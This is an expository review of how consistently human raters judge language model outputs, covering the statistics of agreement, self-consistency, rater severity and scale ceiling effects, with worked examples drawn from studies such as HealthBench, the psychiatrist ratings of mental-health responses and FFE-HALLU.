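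Borgohain and Mariathas also quote the original HealthBench paper's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. Their own breakdown implies 70% to 81%, so the two ranges are probably based on different measures. Physicians disagreed most often (30.0% of cases) on whether the model had sought missing context and least often (19.2%) on whether it had expressed uncertainty properly, with emergency referrals at 25.8%. Medical specialty made little difference, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably once the researchers had corrected for the 300 comparisons between them.

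GDPval's experts choose an overall winner without explicit criteria like MKA's, and may weigh a correct calculation against a better layout. In the ChatInvent study, the raters could see a note on what each answer should contain, and they agreed most on completeness (kappa 0.63). On the other three dimensions, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.27. Agreement was lowest on whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope, where one rater marked a single answer as falling short and another marked 13 of the 30. The overall kappa of 0.54 is higher than the average across the four dimensions because it also counts the raters' agreement that the answers did better on some dimensions than on others.

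Experts can disagree about grading criteria before they read any answers. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 criteria. When experts then graded answers, only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

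The correlation of 0.967 among nine raters is unusual for open-ended responses. The ICC(2,k) of 0.996 next to it is for the average of all nine. A panel figure R for k raters converts to a figure for a single rater like this:

single-rater ICC = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives 0.965, so the high agreement doesn't come from averaging. A wide range of quality among the responses may have raised agreement, and the raters may not have worked independently.

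### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues studied how language models respond to users with mental health problems, a subject on which mistakes can be fatal. They wrote prompts from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how directly the user described it, and collected 90 responses each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each response.

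| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Seriousness of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All of these are poor. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores is more reliable, but its ICC is still only 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

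The alpha of −0.203 is for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the model's limits and recommends professional help. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters never rank responses in opposite orders. If one rater gives every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha over a large set is −0.5. This is because two scores for the same response always come from different raters and so differ, while two scores drawn from the whole table sometimes come from the same rater and match. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists differed mainly in how high they scored and agreed very little on which responses were better.

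Their averages support this. Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19 over all factors, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap between A and C was 1.24 points on empathy and 1.69 on boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). A's boundaries score therefore barely helps predict C's. The researchers stress that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A scored 4 on boundaries, but that is close to C's overall rate.

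The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about a seventh of a point. Disagreement was marginally higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, although the abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The four models differed little overall (0.502 to 0.546), but disagreement reached 0.921 for GPT-5's responses on boundaries, so raters who agree on one model's outputs may not agree on another's.

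After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Psychiatrist A said that safety came first and that the main question was "could this hurt someone?". B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail because the user would close the chat. C emphasised culture and context, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement would not remove it.

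Three raters are too few to support all of that. The disagreement was clearly systematic, but raters A and D in the invented example also differ systematically, and D may just be strict. Each outlook in the study belonged to one psychiatrist, so the ratings can't separate the outlook from how strict that psychiatrist was or how they read the scale. The interviewers also asked the psychiatrists why their ratings had differed, and people asked to explain a habit can usually find a reason.

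The case is strongest for boundaries, because rater C described a rule that would produce C's scores. But the rule also points to a gap in the rubric. A response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither description. Rater A seems to have given credit for the referral, while rater C seems to have marked down the missing disclaimer. If the psychiatrists had rated referrals and disclaimers separately, they would probably have agreed on what each response contained, though their professional opinions might still have differed on whether a disclaimer is necessary.

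The harm scores fit the explanation badly. C gave the highest scores on both harm factors (4.73 and 4.78), and a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm. C was the least worried of the three about harm but the strictest about boundaries and empathy. That could be a coherent view, but Jafari and colleagues take the high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

A better test would recruit several psychiatrists of each outlook, have them declare it before rating, and check whether they agree more within an outlook than across outlooks. Jafari and colleagues also recommend such declarations. They call their result an existence proof and ask for replication. It is convincing as an existence proof, because three qualified people were given the same instructions and their average ratings represent none of them.

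They also doubt that more training would have helped. Evidence from another field is mixed. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts rated people's conversations, not model outputs, for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64, higher than the psychiatrists' but still only moderate.

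### Empathy, question by question

Experts can agree fairly well about emotional support if the question is about something they can point to in the text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, sampled 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. All of the rated replies were human-written. Three experts in communication, who were also authors of the paper, answered 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes, with 50 conversations for each scheme. The median quadratically weighted kappa was 0.58, but the questions varied widely:

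| What the experts rated | Weighted κ for the three pairs of experts |
|---|---|
| Exploring the other person's experiences | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Encouraging the other person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25 to 0.58 |
| Communicating an understanding of the other person's feelings | 0.26 to 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.11 to 0.41 |

Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by how visible the behaviour is. Raters can see a question or a piece of advice in the text, but they have to infer whether a reply would make somebody feel understood. Fluency doesn't fit this explanation. Its kappa was probably low because most of the replies were easy to read, which left little variation for the experts to agree about. On communicating an understanding, two experts reached 0.62 with each other, while the third was below 0.30 with both, so one person's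 interpretation accounts for much of the disagreement.

Quadratically weighted kappa is close to the ICC for absolute agreement, so the two groups can be roughly compared, and the communication experts agreed much more than the psychiatrists. One of the communication experts had trained with another, which may have given them similar standards, and replies from ordinary people probably varied more in quality than responses from four commercial models. The psychiatrists agreed most on two fairly visible things, active listening and practical next steps. They agreed least on boundaries, even though anyone can see whether a response contains a disclaimer, so visible evidence helps only if raters look for the same evidence.

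Crowd workers had answered the same questions about these conversations. Their average rating agreed much less with the experts' median rating (median kappa 0.33) and was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. This shows that the two groups used different standards, but it doesn't show which standard was right.

### Scores, choices and scales

Developers often assume that paired choices make better training data than separate scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of model responses from Anthropic's preference data. The students scored each response from 1 to 5. At another time, they saw the same responses in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and noted whether it was a little or much better. Two students rated each item in both formats. The researchers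 also converted each pair of scores into a choice by comparing them.

| Measure of agreement between two students | Separate scores | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted κ on the five-point ratings | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same choice | 54% | 59% |
| Same choice, or at least one chose neither | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted κ on the choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format is clearly better. Students' paired choices matched exactly a little more often, but they also contradicted each other more often, with one student preferring the first response and the other the second. This counts against the general assumption that comparisons produce cleaner data, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the result may not hold for a narrower question such as which response is more accurate.

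Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that removing items with large disagreements raised the weighted kappa above 0.70 in both formats. They took this as support for the quality of the remaining data, but removing disagreements raises agreement in any dataset, even one that was rated carelessly.

They also argue that few items are inherently ambiguous, because the items that divided students in one format mostly didn't divide them in the other. The correlation between the two sets of disagreements was only 0.2. But with two raters per item, a single slip can make a clear item look ambiguous, and two attentive raters can happen to read an unclear item the same way. The correlation would be low even if some items were consistently harder to judge, so it's weak evidence that the format matters more than the item.

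The range of the scale seems to matter even less than the choice between scores and comparisons. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items came from six collections, only some of which contain model outputs. The paper's reliability figures are for the average of all 12 students' scores, so the table adds the equivalent for one student in brackets.

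| Scale | All 150 items | 25 answers from MT-Bench | 25 summaries from SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 (0.65) | 0.899 (0.43) | 0.930 (0.53) |
| 0–10 | 0.941 (0.57) | 0.895 (0.42) | 0.943 (0.58) |
| 0–100 | 0.953 (0.63) | 0.862 (0.34) | 0.963 (0.68) |

The students agreed most on the narrowest scale when judging answers to open-ended questions, and on the widest when judging summaries. Each group had 25 items, so both differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues recommend 0–5 because LLM judges came closest to the human average on that scale, not because people agreed more with one another. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so raters could make equally fine distinctions on each. For example, 3.7 out of 5 is equivalent to 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested the effect of changing the numbers at the ends of the scale, not whether people agree more when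 they have fewer options.

### Agreement of raters with themselves

Raters who change their answers from one day to the next can't agree consistently with anybody else. Suppose two people hold the same views, but each gives the wrong verdict on 10% of pass-or-fail items by accident. They will agree with each other 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%. If either rated the items again, the new verdicts would also match the old ones 82% of the time. So when raters agree with each other almost as often as they agree with themselves, little of their disagreement can come from differences of opinion.

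Numerical scores have a similar limit. If two raters' random errors are independent, the correlation between their scores should not exceed the square root of the product of their self-correlations (how well each rater's scores correlate with their own repeat scores of the same items). Raters with self-correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 could therefore expect a correlation of at most about 0.69, however similar their views.

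Granqvist and colleagues measured how well experts agreed with each other on 30 ChatInvent answers, and secretly repeated five of the answers to measure how well each expert agreed with themselves. Experts gave a repeated answer the same label 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between two different experts was 0.59. If both figures are accurate, the experts' own inconsistency explains a large part of their disagreement with each other. Five repeated answers are too few to be confident about that, and an expert who remembered an answer would look more consistent than they were.

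Raters can disagree with themselves when the format changes. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students' paired choices matched the choices implied by their own scores 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' paired choices matched each other (59%). Weighted kappa was higher within students (0.50) than between them (0.40), so the students did have some stable preferences, but these did not reliably carry over from one format to the other.

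Raters are least likely to repeat their choice when two responses are close in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between two responses and say whether the better one was slightly or much better. Ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs they had first called "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test set more reliable but leaves out comparisons between responses of similar quality, which matter most when comparing two good models.

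Some reports of high self-agreement use a lenient standard. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first. But two ratings picked at random from a five-point scale are that close 52% of the time, and in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where students rated single responses, two different students were that close on 72% of them. The similarity raters' 100% is well above both figures, but the correlation between different raters was 0.688 for similarity of form and only 0.445 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that each rater was consistent but that they differed over what counts as the same meaning.

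Neither the three psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians rated any case twice. For HealthBench, this means we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from accidental errors, and the share could be large. If two physicians always held the same view but each gave the wrong verdict by accident 13% of the time, they would split on about 22.5% of cases, the rate that Borgohain and Mariathas found. Slips probably don't explain all of this, because physicians split much more often on unclear prompts. But a 13% slip rate would also mean that physicians contradicted themselves on about 22.5% of repeated cases, close to the 25% that Abercrombie and colleagues found for human-written text.

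## Whether raters disagree more about good or bad outputs

Raters do not consistently disagree more about good outputs than bad ones, or the reverse. Some studies find that raters agree most about very good and very bad outputs, but this is partly an effect of the rating scale, because an output's average score can be close to the top or bottom only if most raters gave it similar scores.

### Item variance and the ends of the scale

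Item variance is the spread of different raters' scores on one item. If k raters give scores x₁ to x_k with mean m, then

item variance = ((x₁ − m)² + … + (x_k − m)²) / k

In the invented table, output 1 has scores of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so its mean is 3.8 and its item variance is 1.36. Some researchers divide by k − 1 instead of k, which gives 1.70 for output 1, because a small panel tends to understate the spread among raters in general. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) uses that version in its study of offensive, hateful and toxic text written by humans.

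The obvious way to study disagreement and quality is to plot item variance against mean score. However, the plot has a built-in shape. For any score x from 1 to 5, (x − 1)(5 − x) is zero or more, so its average over the raters is too. Since the variance is the average of x² minus m², it follows that

item variance ≤ (m − 1)(5 − m)

At a mean of 3, this ceiling is 4, and raters reach it only if half give a 1 and half give a 5. At a mean of 4.8, the ceiling is 0.76, which requires nineteen 5s for every 1. The variance is even more limited in small panels. Five raters who use whole numbers can average 4.8 only by giving four 5s and one 4, which makes the variance 0.16.

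With yes-or-no labels, the share of raters who answer yes completely determines the variance. If that share is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses to measure disagreement. A plot of variance against the share of HealthBench physicians who marked a criterion as met would therefore be an arch, whatever the physicians thought.

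The invented example shows how the scale can mislead even when no mean is close to 5.

| Output | Mean | Item variance | Ceiling | Variance as a share of the ceiling | Item variance without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.36 | 3.36 | 40% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 27% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.64 | 3.84 | 17% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.04 | 3.84 | 27% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.96 | 3.36 | 29% | 0.19 |
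| 6 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 2.04 | 31% | 0.19 |

Outputs 3 and 6 have the same variance, but for output 6 it is nearly twice as large a share of the maximum its mean allows. The drop in the last column comes from D, who scores two points below A until the bottom of the scale prevents it, so the drop is not strong evidence that raters A to D agree better about bad outputs. If D could have stayed two points below A by giving output 5 a 0 and output 6 a −1, the variances for those outputs would have been 0.75 and 1.19, at least as high as for any of the better outputs.

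### Errors that only some raters notice

Quality could still affect disagreement for reasons unrelated to the scale. One reason is that some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose every rater would give an output a 5 if it didn't contain a certain mistake, and those who notice the mistake take off three points. If a share q of raters notices it, the mean is 5 − 3q and the item variance is 9q(1 − q). When half the raters notice, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 2.25. When 90% notice, the mean falls to 2.3 and the variance to 0.81. When only 10% notice, the variance is also 0.81, but the mean is 4.7. So raters agree more when nearly all of them notice the mistake, but also when nearly all of them miss it and rate the output too high.

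Raters may miss even a gross error if they are not reading the text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowd workers rating summaries passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible. The researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing.

Other errors are visible only to people with the right training. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. An expert committee gave the models' written rulings 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, and none passed. The committee said that rulings from the most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1, could look professionally drafted to people outside the field. If so, a panel of lawyers would agree that GPT-4.1's ruling was bad, a panel of laypeople might agree that it was good, and a mixed panel would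 disagree. The amount of disagreement would then depend as much on who was on the panel as on the output.

Differences between groups of raters can also make disagreement appear to depend on output quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers' average ratings with those of three people who had developed summarisation systems. The summaries came from 23 systems that predate today's language models. Scores of 4 or 5 counted as acceptable, and scores of 1 to 3 as unacceptable.

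| Quality | Summaries that developers found unacceptable | Summaries the crowd rejected that developers also rejected | Unacceptable summaries that the crowd rejected | Acceptable summaries that the crowd accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 46% | 22% | 82% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 8% | 17% | 78% |
| Fluency | 7% | 9% | 30% | 77% |
| Relevance | 21% | 24% | 17% | 86% |

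The crowd's ratings had very little to do with the developers' judgement of either good or bad summaries. The first two columns of figures are almost the same, which means that a summary the crowd rejected was hardly more likely to be bad than one picked at random. The last two columns show more agreement about good summaries than bad ones, but a person who accepted 80% of the summaries without reading them would also agree with the developers on 80% of the good summaries and 20% of the bad ones. Many of the faults could be detected, since GPT-4 caught between 43% and 71% of the unacceptable summaries, depending on the quality being judged. Li and colleagues compared group averages, so their results also don't show how much the crowd workers disagreed among themselves.

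### Fabricated Persian idioms

Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) make the clearest claim that raters agree more easily on bad outputs. Their test, *FFE-HALLU*, measures how well models know Persian idioms and proverbs. Models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning in one task and a Persian equivalent for an English idiom in another. Two native speakers independently labelled each answer as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as fabricated, which included literal translations.

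| Model | Fabricated, from a meaning | Raters' agreement | κ | Fabricated, from English | Raters' agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 91.5% | 0.84 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 86.5% | 0.82 | 31% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 88.0% | 0.78 | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 83.5% | 0.72 | 62% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 39.5% | 87.5% | 0.66 | 76% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
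| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 94.0% | 0.58 | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

Hosseini and colleagues observe that raters agree more on the answers of models that fabricate more. They explain that native speakers easily recognise a clear fabrication, while stronger models produce more borderline cases. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern depends on one model, Qwen3, which fabricated the most and had the highest agreement in both tasks. Among the other five, agreement was, if anything, lower for the models that fabricated more. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest agreement in both tasks, although it fabricated 42% of its answers in one and 62% in the other. With about 200 answers per model, most of the differences between those five could be due to chance.

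Kappa shows the opposite pattern, since it is lowest for Qwen3, the model with the highest raw agreement. But when models had to supply an idiom from its meaning, Qwen3's kappa of 0.58 is hard to reconcile with the other results. If both raters used the three labels in roughly the published proportions, 94% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.87. Gemma3's 0.66 is also about 0.15 too low. These two figures may be wrong, or they may describe a different set of answers.

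The kappa for Qwen3's translations does fit the published proportions, and it is low because of the prevalence problem. The raters disagreed on only about eight translations, but that is a lot compared with the dozen or so that ended up with a label other than "fabricated". If all eight disagreements were about whether the expression was real, a second rater would confirm about 98% of the "fabricated" labels but only about two thirds of the other labels.

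We can't tell from raw agreement or kappa whether a fabrication is easier to judge than a real idiom, because raters will confirm a rare label less often than a common one even if they make mistakes at the same rate on every kind of answer.

Agreement may depend more on the kind of fabrication than on the amount. The paper describes most of Qwen3's translations as invented or ungrammatical, whereas the two DeepSeek models often merged pieces of real idioms or produced plausible phrases that don't exist. That would explain the low agreement on DeepSeek-V3, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1, whose translations had the second-highest agreement of the six.

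### Conversations and academic answers

Researchers can build differences in quality into the test instead of relying on models to differ. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers wrote dialogues, and models then supplied replies at each point in the conversation. The resulting dataset, UPHELD, also includes two artificial kinds of reply, a random one and the writer's own reply rephrased by GPT-4o. Five raters compared each reply with the writer's original, scoring similarity of content from 1 to 5 and similarity of style on three levels. They also marked whether the reply was a reasonable way to continue.

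Average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed about 25% of the time. Agreement was highest on the random replies, which scored lowest, and the rephrased replies, which scored highest. Agreement on the replies that models wrote themselves was about the same for each model, even though some models scored much higher than others on content and style. This suggests that quality affects agreement at the extremes but makes little difference over the range in which real models score.

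The ceiling on variance would produce high agreement at the extremes even if raters' underlying opinions differed as much there as elsewhere. The instructions also told raters to mark a random or off-topic reply as unreasonable, so some of the agreement on random replies comes from following a clear rule. At the top of the scale, the content and style scores measure closeness to what the writer wrote, and a rephrased copy is close by design. A reply that improved on the original by adding useful detail could score at most 3 for content. UPHELD therefore shows that raters agree about near-copies, which doesn't establish that they agree about excellent replies.

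A smaller study found less disagreement about the better of two systems. In *Advancing Academic Chatbots* (Favero, Salute and Hardt, 2025), eleven people rated answers to questions about academic papers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and completeness. Each system combined a language model with a method of finding relevant passages. GPT-4o-mini with a search by keyword and meaning scored highest, and its ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.51. The same model with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of connections, scored slightly lower and had an average standard deviation of 0.72. Squaring these gives variances of 0.26 and 0.52, so the variance was about twice as high for the lower-scoring system. Both variances are well below the maximum the scale allows, which is 1.75 even at a mean rating of 4.5.

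Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the one with the graph is hard to rank against the others because it came second on scores but won only 27% of its direct comparisons, the lowest share of any system. Favero and colleagues also single out LLaMA 3.3 with the keyword and meaning search for its variable ratings, although LLaMA with the graph had the lowest scores. The standard deviations may include differences between answers as well as between raters, since the raters judged answers about two papers.

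Raters in the study often overlooked unsupported claims if the text sounded plausible, while LLM judges marked such claims down more severely. Agreement among raters may therefore be misleading. When they all miss the same claim, the item's variance stays low and its mean score is too high. A low standard deviation for a polished system could mean that its answers are good or that its mistakes are hard to spot.

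### Good responses of different kinds

Raters may also disagree about outputs that contain no errors. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time could get several good ones, and readers would have different favourites. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of responses to 50 such requests as part of the Infinity-Chat dataset. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs. These panels are large enough to show how opinions on a single item are distributed, which three or five raters can't do reliably.

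The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If p_k is the share of raters who choose option k, then

entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and highest when every option is equally popular. For the comparisons, entropy was mostly high, and for some pairs the raters split almost evenly across all the options. Entropy for the individual scores varied widely between responses. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people can have very different preferences among responses with similar average ratings.

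This is good evidence that a response can divide raters without being wrong, but it doesn't show that good responses divide raters more than bad ones. The requests were all open-ended, so there were no factual questions to compare them with. Entropy also ignores the distance between scores. It is 1 whether raters split evenly between 4 and 5 or between 1 and 5, but the item variance is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second. High entropy on a good response may therefore mean only that raters were split between "good" and "very good".

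When raters compare two responses, how often they disagree depends on the gap in quality between the responses rather than on how good they are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two raters will choose differently half the time if the rewards are equal and about 21% of the time if the rewards differ by 2, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. In UPHELD's pilot study, raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so Subasic and colleagues replaced that question with a yes-or-no judgement of one reply.

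Ties make it harder still to tell disagreement from similar quality. To find the most contested pairs, Jiang and colleagues calculated

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the ties) / all votes

An even split between the two responses gives 0.5, the highest possible value. But the formula also gives 0.5 when all 25 raters call the responses equal, even though they agree. A group of pairs selected this way can therefore include both pairs that split the raters and pairs that everyone rated equal.

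The researchers mainly used these ratings to check automatic scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. These scores correlated less well with people's average ratings among responses of similar quality, and among responses with high disagreement. Restriction of range partly explains the first result, so it doesn't show that automatic scores are less accurate for good responses in general.

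### Split opinions and scattered scores

Variance also can't distinguish a panel split into two opposing camps from one whose scores are merely scattered, and that difference matters for explaining why raters disagree. If all the raters notice a serious fault but some consider it disqualifying and others minor, their scores should form two groups. Ordinary uncertainty about how good an output is should produce scores that cluster around the middle and thin out on either side.

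Zhang and Çöltekin designed the opposition index to detect the first pattern:

opposition index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

On a five-point scale, P_low is the share of raters who give one of the two lowest scores, P_mid the share who give the middle score, and P_high the share who give one of the two highest. The index ranges from 0, when at least one end has no raters, to 1, when half the raters are at each end.

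Suppose that ten people rate two outputs:

| Output | Scores | Mean | Item variance | P_low | P_mid | P_high | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diffuse | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The two outputs have the same mean and variance, but raters of the first output split into two camps, while raters of the second form a large middle group with a few people on either side. The index doesn't measure how far apart the camps are, so it should be reported with the variance. If the first panel had given five 1s and five 5s, the index would still be 1, but the variance would rise from 1 to 4.

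One comment in the data that Zhang and Çöltekin used condemns men for insulting their girlfriends and repeats the insults. On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), three raters gave it a 0 and two gave it a 2, so the index is 0.8. Some raters apparently judged the words and others the intention. Raters of model outputs could split in the same way over a response that quotes a slur to explain it, though the study didn't test any model outputs.

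In a small panel, one rater can make an output look polarised. In the invented table, output 5 has the highest index, 0.40, because E gave it a 4 and everyone else gave it a 1 or 2. A rater who misread the scale would have the same effect as one who represented a real minority. When Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict the index from the text alone, the models predicted only about 0.4 for the most polarised comments. They suggest that the causes include noise as well as differences between raters that can't be inferred from the text.

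The rating scale also limits the index. For an output with a mean of 4.8, at most one rater in 15 can have given a 1 or 2, so the index can't exceed about 0.13. Highly rated outputs will therefore look less polarised than average ones even if the minority who dislike them feel just as strongly. As for serious faults, the psychiatrists who rated mental health responses disagreed only slightly more when suicide was involved, and three raters per response are too few to show whether they formed stable camps.

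### Separating quality from the scale

Researchers who want to know whether quality itself affects disagreement need a measure of quality that doesn't use the scores whose spread they are studying. Otherwise, chance can create a relationship between the two. Suppose that 90% of all possible raters would give an output a 5 and the other 10% would give it a 2. A random panel of five has a 59% chance of including nobody from the minority, which gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 0. It has a 33% chance of including exactly one, which gives a mean of 4.4 and a variance of 1.44. The same output can therefore look excellent and uncontroversial to one panel but good and contested to another, only because different people were sampled.

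Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, warn of a similar problem in a study of 7,083 human-written conference papers. They grouped the papers by average reviewer score and then measured how far LLM scores were from that same average, so the groups were bound to differ to some extent. They also report that the standard deviation of human scores fell from 0.603 in the lowest group to 0.469 in the highest. These figures appear to measure how much the papers' average scores vary within each group rather than how much the reviewers of one paper disagree, so they probably don't show that reviewers agree more about good papers.

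One solution is to split each output's raters at random into two halves, using one to estimate the output's quality and the other to measure disagreement. Another is to plant errors in a good output, from obvious to subtle, so that its quality is known in advance. This also shows how many raters notice each error. Either way, researchers should keep the outputs that raters disagree about, since removing them would bias the comparison.

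To work out what the scale alone would produce, suppose that raters' private opinions of an output follow a normal distribution around its true quality, with a standard deviation of 1 for every output, and that each rater reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. True quality can be above 5, because some outputs are better than they need to be for a top score.

| True quality | Mean score | Item variance | Variance as a share of the ceiling |
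|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.02 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.62 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 6 | 4.93 | 0.08 | 28% |

Item variance falls by more than 90% between the first row and the last, although the raters' private opinions differ by the same amount in both. As a share of the ceiling, the variance hardly changes. Dividing the variance by the ceiling is therefore a reasonable quick correction, at least if opinions vary roughly as they do here and the panel is large.

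A fuller analysis would fit this model to the actual ratings, adjusting for each rater's severity, and then fit a second version in which the spread of private opinions can change with quality. If the second version predicts new ratings clearly better, quality affects disagreement in a way that the scale can't explain. The second version should allow the spread to rise and then fall as quality increases, because errors that half the raters notice could make middling outputs the most contested.

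This analysis needs many ratings per item. For roughly normal scores, the variance calculated from five raters has a standard error of about 71% of its true value, so a plot of single items would be mostly noise. With 25 raters, the standard error falls to about 29%. Infinity-Chat has 25 ratings for each of its 750 responses, which is enough to split each response's raters into two groups and try the analysis on open-ended requests.

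## Modelling individual raters: severity, scale use and error rates

A rater's severity matters most when raters see different outputs. In the invented table, A averages 3.33 and D averages 1.83 on the same six outputs, so an output that only D sees will score about 1.5 points lower than if only A had seen it. This difference can reverse a ranking. The full panel preferred output 1 (mean 3.8) to output 3 (mean 3.4), but if only D had scored output 1 and only A had scored output 3, output 1 would have scored 3 and output 3 would have scored 4.

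The simplest correction is to subtract from each score the difference between that rater's average and the panel's average of 2.93. A's average is 0.40 above the panel's and D's is 1.10 below, so D's 3 becomes 4.10, A's 4 becomes 3.60, and output 1 is ahead again. This only works because A and D scored the same outputs. If D had scored only outputs 4 to 6, D's average would have been 1.00, and nobody could tell how much of that was due to D's strictness and how much to the quality of the outputs.

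### Which rater scores which system

Correcting for severity can be unnecessary when every rater scores every system, because a strict rater then lowers all the systems' averages about equally. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people rated creative proposals from teams, some of which had used AI. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but correcting for severity left the teams' scores unchanged because every rater had scored every submission. Krippendorff's alpha was still close to zero, since it counts differences between raters' averages as disagreement. The raters also differed in more than severity, as the correlations between their team scores were only 0.35 to 0.55.

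The best evidence on rater assignment comes from a machine translation study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). Professional translators marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. Three translators rated each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing whose ratings to include. They measured stability as the chance that a second study would put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

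For German, stability roughly doubled when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document, compared with unrestricted assignment. Stability also improved, though usually less, when each rater scored an equal number of translations from every system but from different documents. This second arrangement balances differences in raters' general strictness, but not their reactions to particular documents.

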